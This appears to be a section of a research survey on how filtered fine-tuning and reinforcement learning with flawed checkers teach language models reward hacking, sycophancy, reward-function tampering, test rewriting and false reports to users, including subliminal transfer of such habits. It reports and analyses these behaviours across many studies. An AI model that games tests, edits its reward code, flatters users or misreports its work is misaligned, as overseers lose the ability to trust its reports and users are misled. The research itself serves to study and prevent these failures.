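*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and consistent checker errors in reinforcement learning on sums of decimal numbers. With an accurate checker, training raised two models' scores from about 20% to 90%. Random errors only delayed this gain, and so did consistently rejecting certain correct answers. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

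Checkers that consistently accepted certain kinds of wrong answer did lasting damage. A checker that accepted any answer close to the right one soon accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and progress stalled. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off below the score it could have reached. When the checker accepted any output containing "python", the model wrote code and made up the code's output, and its true score fell almost to zero.

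The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it gave worse results. The outcomes depended more on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour occurred with right or wrong answers. Rare behaviours that occurred with wrong answers tended to disappear.

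Using an accurate checker for a tenth of the training steps mostly prevented the stalls, but preventing the collapse required using it for half of them. A developer who can't use the checker that often can still track the share of the model's wrong answers that the filter accepts in each round. If that share grows, the model is probably learning to produce wrong answers that pass, since random filter errors would occur at the same rate throughout training.

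## Reward hacking learned from accepted samples

On some training tasks, misbehaving is the most reliable way to pass the filter. Several groups have built such tasks, run expert iteration on them, and checked whether the model misbehaved on tasks it had never trained on. It often did, though the most serious misbehaviour stayed very rare.

### Four datasets for training and four for testing

In 2024, researchers tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with eight multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset rewarded a dishonest, unethical or otherwise wrong answer with a score of 1 and gave a good answer 0. They trained the model on four datasets and held out the other four, which had more serious hacks.

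| Dataset | Use | Answer that scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Training | Agreeing with the user's stated opinion |
| Facts | Training | Agreeing with the user's factual mistake |
| Beliefs | Training | Telling people what they already believe, when events they didn't see have made it false |
| Revealed scores | Training | Choosing whichever answer a grader says will earn the most points |
| Approval | Held out | An unethical action that pleases a person |
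| Reward | Held out | An unethical action that earns the model a reward |
| Code selection | Held out | Code that only returns the listed test outputs, one of which is wrong, instead of a sound solution |
| Email assistant | Held out | Telling the user to ignore an email that accuses the assistant of misconduct |

The model reasoned in a scratchpad before each answer. The researchers told it that neither the user nor the scoring model could see the scratchpad, and they left it out of the scoring. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each of 400 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

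Hacking on the held-out datasets rose 2.6-fold on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 for code selection. According to GPT-4 Turbo's labels of sampled scratchpad text, the model more often considered what the user or grader believed and how its answer would be scored after it was trained. This reasoning earns points on several of the training datasets, which may be why it carried over to new ones.

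Best-of-5 is mild selection, but because the score was pass/fail, 15 rounds of it come close to training on hacks alone. Repeated best-of-5 similarly took a behaviour from 5% of outputs to nearly all of them. For a hack that starts in 20% of answers, the total shift over all rounds is at most 1.6 nats, which would count as mild even for a single round.

The 15-round run had no unfiltered control, so fine-tuning itself may explain part of the rise. In a related experiment, training GPT-3.5 on honest answers written by GPT-4 also increased hacking in most settings. A smaller test with a better control used GPT-3.5's own answers to the opinion questions, fine-tuning one copy on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unselected answers. This single round of filtering for agreement increased hacking on every dataset except code selection and the email assistant, the two least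 like the training questions.

### From flattery to tampering with the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning small hacks leads a model to serious ones. They took a model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests, and gave it a sequence of tasks that allowed increasingly serious hacks. It could score well by agreeing with a user's politics, then by praising bad poetry, then by falsely reporting that a checklist was complete (in two versions of the task). They ran one round of expert iteration on each task except the last, accepting attempts that scored above a threshold. The last task, used only for testing, gave the model access to a copy of the code that computed its reward.

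Some of the trained models edited that code even though no accepted sample showed such an edit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that Denison and colleagues found such behaviour only in "very rare cases".

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) repeated the curriculum with GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to be honest and harmless, and replaced the political questions with philosophical ones. In the final task, the user asks how many training episodes have run, a number that no file records. The model can instead find and edit both its reward function and the test that checks it.

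The researchers collected training samples in two ways, with the same budget of output tokens. In ordinary expert iteration, the model had one attempt per conversation. In the other version, it had up to five, and after each failure it saw its score and wrote a reflection on how to do better. The researchers added only the successful attempt to the training set. They stopped a run if a task yielded fewer than 10 accepted samples.

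| Task | Accepted samples, ordinary (three runs) | Accepted samples, with reflection (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing about philosophy | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Praising poor poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| False checklist, first version | stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| False checklist, second version | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, stopped |

Ordinary expert iteration produced no reward tampering. With reflection, tampering appeared in two of the three runs, again very rarely. The comparison is limited because only one ordinary run completed the curriculum and each model was tested on 1,024 attempts. Observing no tampering in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

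Before any training, GPT-4o-mini made no false checklist report in 10,240 single attempts at either version. With reflection, it made one in 2% of conversations on the second version. Reflection therefore supplied samples that the model would almost never have produced from the plain prompt, much as hints do in STaR. Best-of-$n$ can make an output at most $n$ times as likely, but that limit doesn't apply to these samples.

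In the ordinary run that continued, training on flattery was enough to produce 19 false reports on the first checklist. After training on those 19, the model produced 342 on the second, using at most one-fifteenth of the token budget. The two versions differ only in how they present the checklist. A base rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the third or fourth round.

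### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a less contrived source of reward, ratings from language models that played users. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. Others asked for a booking, which always failed because of a software error they couldn't see.

In each round, the researchers trained the model with KTO, using the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. Keeping the top sixteenth amounts to 2.77 nats of selection, which is more than mild, and KTO also pushes the model away from the bad examples. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and theft, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The original model behaved almost entirely well except when users asked whether to try something risky.

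They also ran preliminary experiments with a form of expert iteration, which fine-tuned only on the best conversations. They report similar results, though convergence was slower and less reliable, but give no figures. Negative examples therefore don't seem necessary for this kind of hacking, although they may speed it up.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their profiles and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't differ from the original model's. As with the callers who failed an identity check, a low overall rate of hacking can hide a high rate in one situation. Ranking conversations across all users can make this worse, because when only the top sixteenth are kept, this 2% of users can supply up to 32% of the training set.

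When a second filter, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings. It instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter let through more often.

### Base rates and the luck of discovery

A filter can't select a hack that never appears among the samples. The GPT-3.5 experiment drew 2,000 answers per round. A hack with a base rate of one in 10,000 would have an 18% chance of appearing in the first round and, even if its rate never changed, a 95% chance of appearing within 15 rounds. If it appears once and is selected, its share of the training set is one in 400, which is 25 times its base rate. But averaged over many runs, the increase in one round is at most fivefold, because most runs don't draw the hack in that round. Luck in the early rounds may be why identical runs by McKee-Reid and colleagues diverged so much.

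The cleanest measurements of the base rate's effect come from reinforcement learning. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly added a bonus for using one word. They repeated this with words that the model initially used at different rates.

| Bonus word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half contain it |
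|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.6% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. At its initial frequency, it would appear in only about one in five batches of 128 stories, but this rarity delayed the hack rather than preventing it. Each step used fresh samples, so 100 steps resemble 100 very small rounds of expert iteration. A developer who filters once and stops would see far less growth from the same starting point.

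A measured hacking rate of zero before training is weak evidence that a model won't learn to hack over many rounds. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a coding model whose measured hacking rate rose from 0.0% before reinforcement learning to 49.8% after it.

Successful attempts also matter more than the total number of attempts. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models under reinforcement learning began by rewriting the unit tests, but often wrote checks that their own code failed. These attempts received no reward, so they became less frequent. When honest solutions stopped improving, the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. An outcome filter would have discarded the failed attempts and kept the successful ones, so a count of all attempts can be too high or too low as a base rate.

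How quickly a model learns a reward hack also depends on how often honest work passes. Prime Intellect gave its model a list of writing rules and a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the outputs after 38 steps when only perfect compliance with the rules counted, which the model almost never managed. This took 77 steps when the rules were moderately hard and partial credit was available, and 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model had nothing left to learn.

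Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that reward hacking similarly depended on difficulty in preference training on pairs of a model's own answers, one it had judged right and one it had judged wrong. On school maths in a format that suppressed reasoning, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap between the two rates was only about 9 points. No hacking appeared on a test of factual questions, where the model started at 89%, or when the reward was an exact match with the reference answer.

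A model's initial hacking rate predicts less when other settings vary. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems and noted when at least half of a model's samples were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Drawing more samples per prompt made models reach it sooner, probably because rare hacks then turned up earlier. Training on easy problems first also tended to make them reach it sooner. The researchers fitted a small simulator to a few runs and used it to choose better prompt orders, which delayed that point by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

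Reward hacking can start only if the base rate of successful hacks is high enough, and whether it then does depends largely on the number of fresh samples and rounds. Nobody seems to have varied the base rate systematically under filtered fine-tuning. The same reasoning should apply there, but hacking may develop at a different speed.

### When an ordinary filter lets a few hacks through

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to routine practice. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one containing the problem and the other containing the test that checks the solution. A model can solve the puzzle, or it can edit either file so that the test passes. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of those were hacks. Nobody had asked the model to cheat, but it sometimes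 did when it couldn't find a solution.

This filter accepted about 97% of attempts, which amounts to roughly 0.03 nats of selection. It could have raised the share of hacks by only a few per cent of its original value, so the problem was that it didn't remove them.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on the accepted attempts. The models still almost never hacked, as the argument from imitation predicts. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the same faulty test as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to hack when it went through reinforcement learning directly, but with fine-tuning first, it hacked on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the 1.2% before fine-tuning and repeated everything else, its hacking stayed near zero. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any condition.

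Some models hacked less with the same contaminated training. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, and the hacking rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether the smaller models' training data had contained too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 attempts in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. With 5%, two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models levelled off at hacking rates of about 19% and 40%. With the larger shares, they reached 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three shares, but more slowly with 5%.

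The habit also spread to other tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, a separate coding test, Qwen2.5-7B began writing programs that returned the visible tests' expected outputs. An automated monitor judged 3% of the solutions that passed those tests to be hacks before any training, and 38% after both stages.

### Training on nothing but exploits

Other researchers have fine-tuned models directly on hacks, the extreme case that repeated filtering approaches. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models trained on demonstrations of low-stakes hacks found new hacks in new environments and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models consistently learned to hack under reinforcement learning but showed misalignment on only some of the tests for it.

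Model families differ here too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit in coding problems, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to hack, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B both found about 35% of the new exploits. When not prompted to hack, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. The researchers had earlier tried many forms of reinforcement learning on 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless told to look for hacks.

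EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, a later experiment, tracked how the habit develops. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on exploits raised its rate of exploiting held-out kinds of problem from 0.03% to 61% in about one and a half passes over the data. Two control models, trained on other material, stayed below 10%. Most of the early exploits looked accidental, and the model's reasoning didn't mention cheating. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of exploits had no exploit-related words in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% later. A developer who screens accepted samples by reading their reasoning could therefore miss many of the hacks that start the habit.

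### How closely these settings resemble real training

Most of these experiments make hacking far more rewarding than usual. All prompts in the 15 rounds of GPT-3.5 training were hackable. When McKee-Reid and colleagues ran the curriculum of Denison and colleagues, cheating was the only way to reach the threshold, so every accepted sample was a hack. In ordinary training, honest work usually passes and few tasks offer an easy way to cheat. If 2% of prompts are hackable and the developer keeps one output per prompt, hacks can make up at most 2% of the training set.

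The experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues show that 1% or 2% can be enough, but in both cases the model then trained further against a reward that favoured the hack. Neither experiment shows that a single round of filtering on such data does noticeable harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up, such as a booking tool that always fails, are unrealistic.

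The hacks were also simple. The GPT-3.5 researchers abandoned some subtler ones because the model couldn't carry them out, and EleutherAI put hints about each exploit in its prompts. Newer models need less help. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on text games that contained planted exploits, and let each model remember its earlier games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all hacked, often after several games of honest wins and losses, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in that setting. A developer who collects winning runs from long sessions like these could accept many more hacks than they would expect from testing single games.

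## Traits that the filter does not measure

A filter that checks only final answers doesn't measure a solution's tone, how honestly it expresses uncertainty, or which options the model considered and rejected. Fine-tuning on the accepted solutions can still change all of these. If a trait is more common among accepted outputs than rejected ones, selection makes it more common in the fine-tuned model. Accepted samples can also contain reasoning the developer wouldn't want, even though it led to a good result, and statistical traces of the model that wrote them, too faint for a reader to notice.

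### When selection changes a trait

Let $T(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ has some trait and 0 if not, and let $w(y)$ be its density ratio under selection. The density ratio averages 1 over the base distribution, so the change in the trait's frequency is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[T]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[T]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[wT]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[T]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,T)$$

A pass/fail filter changes the average of a trait $T$ by the covariance between passing and $T$, divided by the acceptance rate. For best-of-n, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the change as $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(u^{n-1},T)$, where $u$ is the output's rank by score, scaled from 0 to 1.

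Suppose a tenth of a model's maths solutions open by praising the question. If these solutions pass the filter as often as the others, they remain a tenth of the accepted solutions, however strict the filter is. If 60% of them pass and only 50% of the others do, they make up 11.8% of the accepted solutions. If the same pass rates hold on new problems and the model copies the accepted solutions exactly, their share reaches 41% after ten rounds.

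Africa and Mani prove a related result for best-of-n. If a trait never becomes rarer as the score rises, its frequency among the selected outputs never falls as n increases from 1. The reverse holds for a trait that never becomes more common as the score rises. This is because the highest of n scores tends to be higher than a single score.

The frequency of a trait that is most common at middling scores is harder to predict. Suppose a trait appears only in outputs between the 80th and 90th percentiles by score. Best-of-n returns one of these with probability $0.9^n-0.8^n$, which is 10% for a single sample, 26% for best-of-8, 16% for best-of-16 and 3% for best-of-32. Measuring the trait at one value of n therefore doesn't show how common it will be at another.

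### Sycophancy under best-of-n

The best-known test of this kind concerns sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of responses. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

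They then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Selection made the model less likely to change its answers to suit a user's stated belief or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. However, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes during its reinforcement learning.

Under the covariance formula, a reward model can discourage flattery in one model's responses and encourage it in another's, because the covariance depends on the outputs and prompts as well as on the score. Reinforcement learning also typically moves a model further than best-of-32 does.

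Selection with a reward model can reduce sycophancy even if the reward model doesn't penalize it enough. Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model consistently chose less sycophantic responses when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. They also had the helpful-only model write deliberately sycophantic responses to users' misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, best-of-4,096 selection with the ordinary reward model still chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

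### Training models with known faults

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether training on a model's own answers changes faults that the training doesn't target. They fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

- reward hacking, such as hard-coding the expected results of tests
- emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on other topics
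- reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews
- sycophancy, in the form of confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems

They then applied seven methods of consistency training, which trains a model to give answers consistent with each other. Two of them train the model to respond the same way with and without a biasing cue, and use no filter. The other five generate new answers for ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares those five with an unselected control and with selection by an outside reward model.

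| Source of the training answers | Runs in which reward hacking fell | Mean change (points) | Runs in which sycophancy fell | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: one answer, using the likeliest token at each step | 70% | −7.1 | 30% | −0.7 |
| Most confident of three samples | 44% | −2.8 | 12% | +4.2 |
| Best of three decoding methods, according to a ranking model | 80% | −27.7 | 42% | −1.7 |
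| Answers that agree with the model's answer in another format | 44% | −2.0 | 20% | +4.2 |
| The model's revision of its own draft | 80% | −11.6 | 24% | +7.8 |
| One sample with the model's own score attached | 40% | −1.5 | 24% | +6.0 |
| Best of several samples, according to an outside reward model | 65% | −6.2 | 10% | +1.5 |

The last row comes from the paper's table on the outside reward model, and the others come from its table comparing the methods with the control. Neither table includes the 70-billion-parameter models. The main text gives 74% instead of 80% for the two methods that most often reduced hacking, apparently because it includes two runs at 70 billion parameters. The text also counts 602 runs, while the table of significance tests adds up to 682. This is probably because the text counts 80 runs for the two cue-based methods together, when there were 80 for each.

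#### Reward hacking fell without selection

Reward hacking fell in 14 of the 20 control runs, where there was nothing to select, and three of the five methods reduced it less on average than the control did. Selection therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The exception is choosing among decoding methods, which reduced hacking by 28.9 points more than the control in matched runs. The control alone is modest evidence, since 14 falls in 20 runs could be chance. Emergent misalignment fell in 16 of the 20 control runs, though the average change was under one point.

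Africa and Mani also tested different numbers of candidates (k) on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hack.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident sample | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Choice among decodings | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Highest self-assigned score | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

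Hacking fell under all three methods at k = 1, and larger values of k did not reliably reduce it further. The sizes of these changes are hard to interpret. The table gives a starting rate of 22.78%, but a companion table with the same starting rate reports a fall of 39.0%, which cannot be in percentage points. A third table, covering several models, gives an average starting rate of 76.1%.

A rate of 22.78% is 41 in 180, and most of the changes are multiples of 1/41, so the changes are probably relative to 41 hacks in 180 tests. The largest fall at k = 1 would then be nine hacks, which is only slightly more than one standard error if the tests are independent. If so, the experiment is too noisy to show which k is best, and the control runs are better evidence that hacking falls without selection.

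Score was also usually only weakly related to misalignment. When Africa and Mani sorted outputs into tenths by score, the rate of misalignment mostly varied by less than 10 percentage points (from 47% to 56% in one case). If the rate changed steadily with rank, best-of-3 selection would shift it by only about 2.5 points. On one steeper curve, hacking was less common among the highest-scoring outputs than among the lowest-scoring ones. By their own theorem, selection should then reduce hacking, but they misread the curve as consistent with an increase.

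They attribute most of the changes to differences between the new training answers and the model's usual outputs. In one test, they replaced half of the answers with another model's. The fall in hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0% with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but shrank from 24.9% to 2.4% with answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures are for the same condition, so the difference between them gives some idea of the noise.

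Larger models showed the opposite pattern. In the table for 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, so further training on their own answers reinforces this behavior. But the ten runs cover only two models with one random seed each, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent runs would.

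#### Why the sycophancy result is weaker than it looks

Sycophancy rose on average under four of the five methods but not in the control, and only 2 of the 20 runs with an outside reward model reduced it. Africa and Mani conclude that selection contributes to sycophancy, but the table gives some reasons to doubt this. The two methods with the largest average increases use a single revised or scored answer and don't choose among candidates. Choosing among decoding methods, which does involve selection, slightly reduced sycophancy on average.

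Sampling temperature is another possible cause, as Africa and Mani acknowledge. The control always used the most likely token, while several of the other methods sampled at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7. Africa and Mani argue that the revision method partly addresses this because its drafts used the most likely token, but its revisions were sampled at 0.6. A better control would draw the same candidates at the same temperature and keep one at random.

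The share of runs in which sycophancy fell can also mislead, because it groups runs with no change with runs in which sycophancy rose. In the control runs, sycophancy fell slightly on average, but it fell in only 30% of them.

The average increase also comes almost entirely from one model. In the paper's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average increase across all five smaller models and all five methods was 4.1 points, so the other four models averaged only about 0.2. The study is therefore good evidence that training on selected answers can increase sycophancy in a model without instruction tuning, but weak evidence that it usually does.

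Consistency training also changed a trait that none of the methods scored. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The main text correctly treats this as a loss of safety, although one passage in the appendix treats higher scores as safer. Africa and Mani don't report the change separately for the control, so selection may not have caused it.

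### Reasoning that leads to an honest answer

A model can learn to cheat from filtered outputs even when the filter classifies every result correctly. In 2025, researchers showed this with GPT-4o-mini on short coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A hack includes a special case to pass that test, which an honest solution fails.

In one experiment, researchers sampled ten solutions per problem with a system prompt that encouraged special-casing, which produced hacks 28% of the time. They used a judge model and manual inspection to keep only the honest solutions, which left 146 samples. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these samples. The model hacked more on new problems from the same set, although it had trained on no hacks. Fine-tuning on the same samples with the system prompt included made the model hack less.

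The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before its code. Half of the accepted samples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Because the training data omitted the system prompt, it taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, even though every sample ended with honest code.

The effect depended on how much a model already hacked. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same samples, GPT-4o hacked more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

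The same training data could raise one model's hacking rate and lower another's. Suppose that, after training, any model considers a hack on half of all problems and carries it out in a fifth of those cases, so it hacks on 10% of problems. The hacking rate of a model that previously considered hacks on 10% of problems and carried out half of them would rise from 5% to 10%, while that of a model that considered them on 90% of problems and carried out four-fifths of them would fall from 72% to 10%.

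Critics pointed out that some of the accepted reasoning was openly suspicious, so the result is less surprising than the phrase "perfect labels" suggests. In one sample, the model considered working around the wrong expected results before deciding to write the correct logic. The researchers replied that most of the reasoning was innocent. Of ten samples they chose at random, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline.

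A more serious gap is that the experiments didn't include a model trained on the code without the reasoning, or on rewritten reasoning. Either test would help show whether the reasoning caused the increase. A hidden pattern specific to GPT-4o-mini may have contributed, since that model showed the largest effect, but the increase in GPT-4o suggests that such a pattern wasn't the only cause.

Another objection is that the filter may have removed the problems that are easiest to hack, leaving those where a model thinks about hacking but rarely does it. Drawing ten samples per problem limits this effect, because even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten solutions is honest.

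The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current leading models hack, but it could still matter whenever developers sample with one prompt and train with another. As with STaR's hints, the safety bound for filtering is then little reassurance, because a habit that the sampling prompt made common can be just as common in the training data, even if the model rarely showed it under the ordinary prompt.

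### Traces of the model that wrote the samples

Training data can pass on a trait even when it contains no reasoning and has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original set-up and repeats part of it. The experimenters give a teacher model a trait, for example with a system prompt that says it loves owls. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything malformed or related to the trait. A student that starts from the same underlying model trains on the remaining sequences and begins to name owls as its favourite animal.

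#### Why filtering the content may not help

A short calculation suggests why dropping outputs doesn't block the transfer. Let the student start with parameters $\theta_0$ and let the teacher have slightly different parameters, $\theta_0+\Delta$. Write $\pi_0$ for the student's starting distribution and $g(y)=\nabla\log\pi_0(y)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes output $y$ likelier. To a first approximation, the teacher produces $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)\,(1+g(y)\cdot\Delta)$. The student's average update on the accepted outputs is then proportional to

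$$\sum_{y\text{ passes}}\pi_0(y)\,g(y)\;+\sum_{y\text{ passes}}\pi_0(y)\,\big(g(y)\cdot\Delta\big)\,g(y)$$

The left-hand sum is the update from filtering the student's own outputs. The right-hand sum is the extra effect of using the teacher's outputs, and its component in the direction of $\Delta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{y\text{ passes}}\pi_0(y)\,\big(g(y)\cdot\Delta\big)^2\ \ge 0$$

A filter can remove terms from this sum but can't make it negative, so the extra effect never pushes the student away from the teacher's parameters, whatever the filter checks. The calculation holds only for small differences, and it doesn't show how much of the trait will appear in the student's behaviour.

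It also requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a teacher trained to count letters. A student built on a different model counted correctly 9.5% of the time after training on the teacher's unrelated answers, compared with 9.3% for its control.

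Experiments also suggest that checking content is not enough. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it barely beat chance (0.53, where guessing scores 0.50). In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text increased students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

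#### From favourite animals to hacking

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a habit of hacking can spread this way. They altered the internal activity of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board state. This teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences, which they filtered only for format. Students trained on these sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the hacking alteration.

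Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the single token it sampled. The chess result therefore probably overstates the risk for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which normally uses only sampled tokens. Transfer through sampled tokens was less reliable in the other experiments. Training on the letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when both models trained only their attention layers. A control student scored 26.6%. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students picked up some of this habit from 90,000 number sequences with the teacher's probabilities, but a student that saw only sampled tokens needed 4.5 million sequences and showed the habit at most 17% of the time.

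Broader misalignment can spread too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teacher models to be misaligned and had student models learn from them on harmless prompts. Students became misaligned when they trained on the teacher's answers, and more so when they also learned from its probabilities. Misalignment spread even when the student wrote every answer itself and the teacher only scored its tokens. The paper also cites research on reward hacking in production training, where filtering out the hacking episodes didn't prevent later misalignment.

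#### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning has been replicated, but its strength varies greatly between models. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of responses after training on data from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for a control. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen even became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favoured those animals. Africa and Mani planned to include subliminal learning among their faults, but dropped it because fewer than a fifth of 25 attempts produced a measurable preference.

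*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this variation to the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's capacity depends on a setting called its rank. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. After training with Qwen's default system prompt, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its responses under the same prompt but only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

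Dubiński and colleagues and van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their experiments don't show that the effect survives full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues tested simple preferences in small models, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning also blocks more complex traits.

#### When this matters for filtered fine-tuning

A model that trains on its own fresh samples, drawn with the same prompt, has no separate teacher, so $\Delta$ in the calculation above is zero and only the effect of the filter remains. The risk arises when the samples come from an altered version of the same model. This is common, because many developers restart from an earlier version and train it on samples from a later one, as in STaR, ReST-EM and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0.

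Restarting may therefore fail to remove a habit picked up in an earlier round, even if no accepted sample shows the habit. Nobody seems to have tested this with correct solutions to ordinary tasks. A direct test would give one version of a model a known bad habit, train a fresh copy of the original model on that version's correct maths solutions, and compare it with a copy trained on correct solutions from an unaltered version. Until then, developers can check both the samples and the model that supplies them for bad habits.
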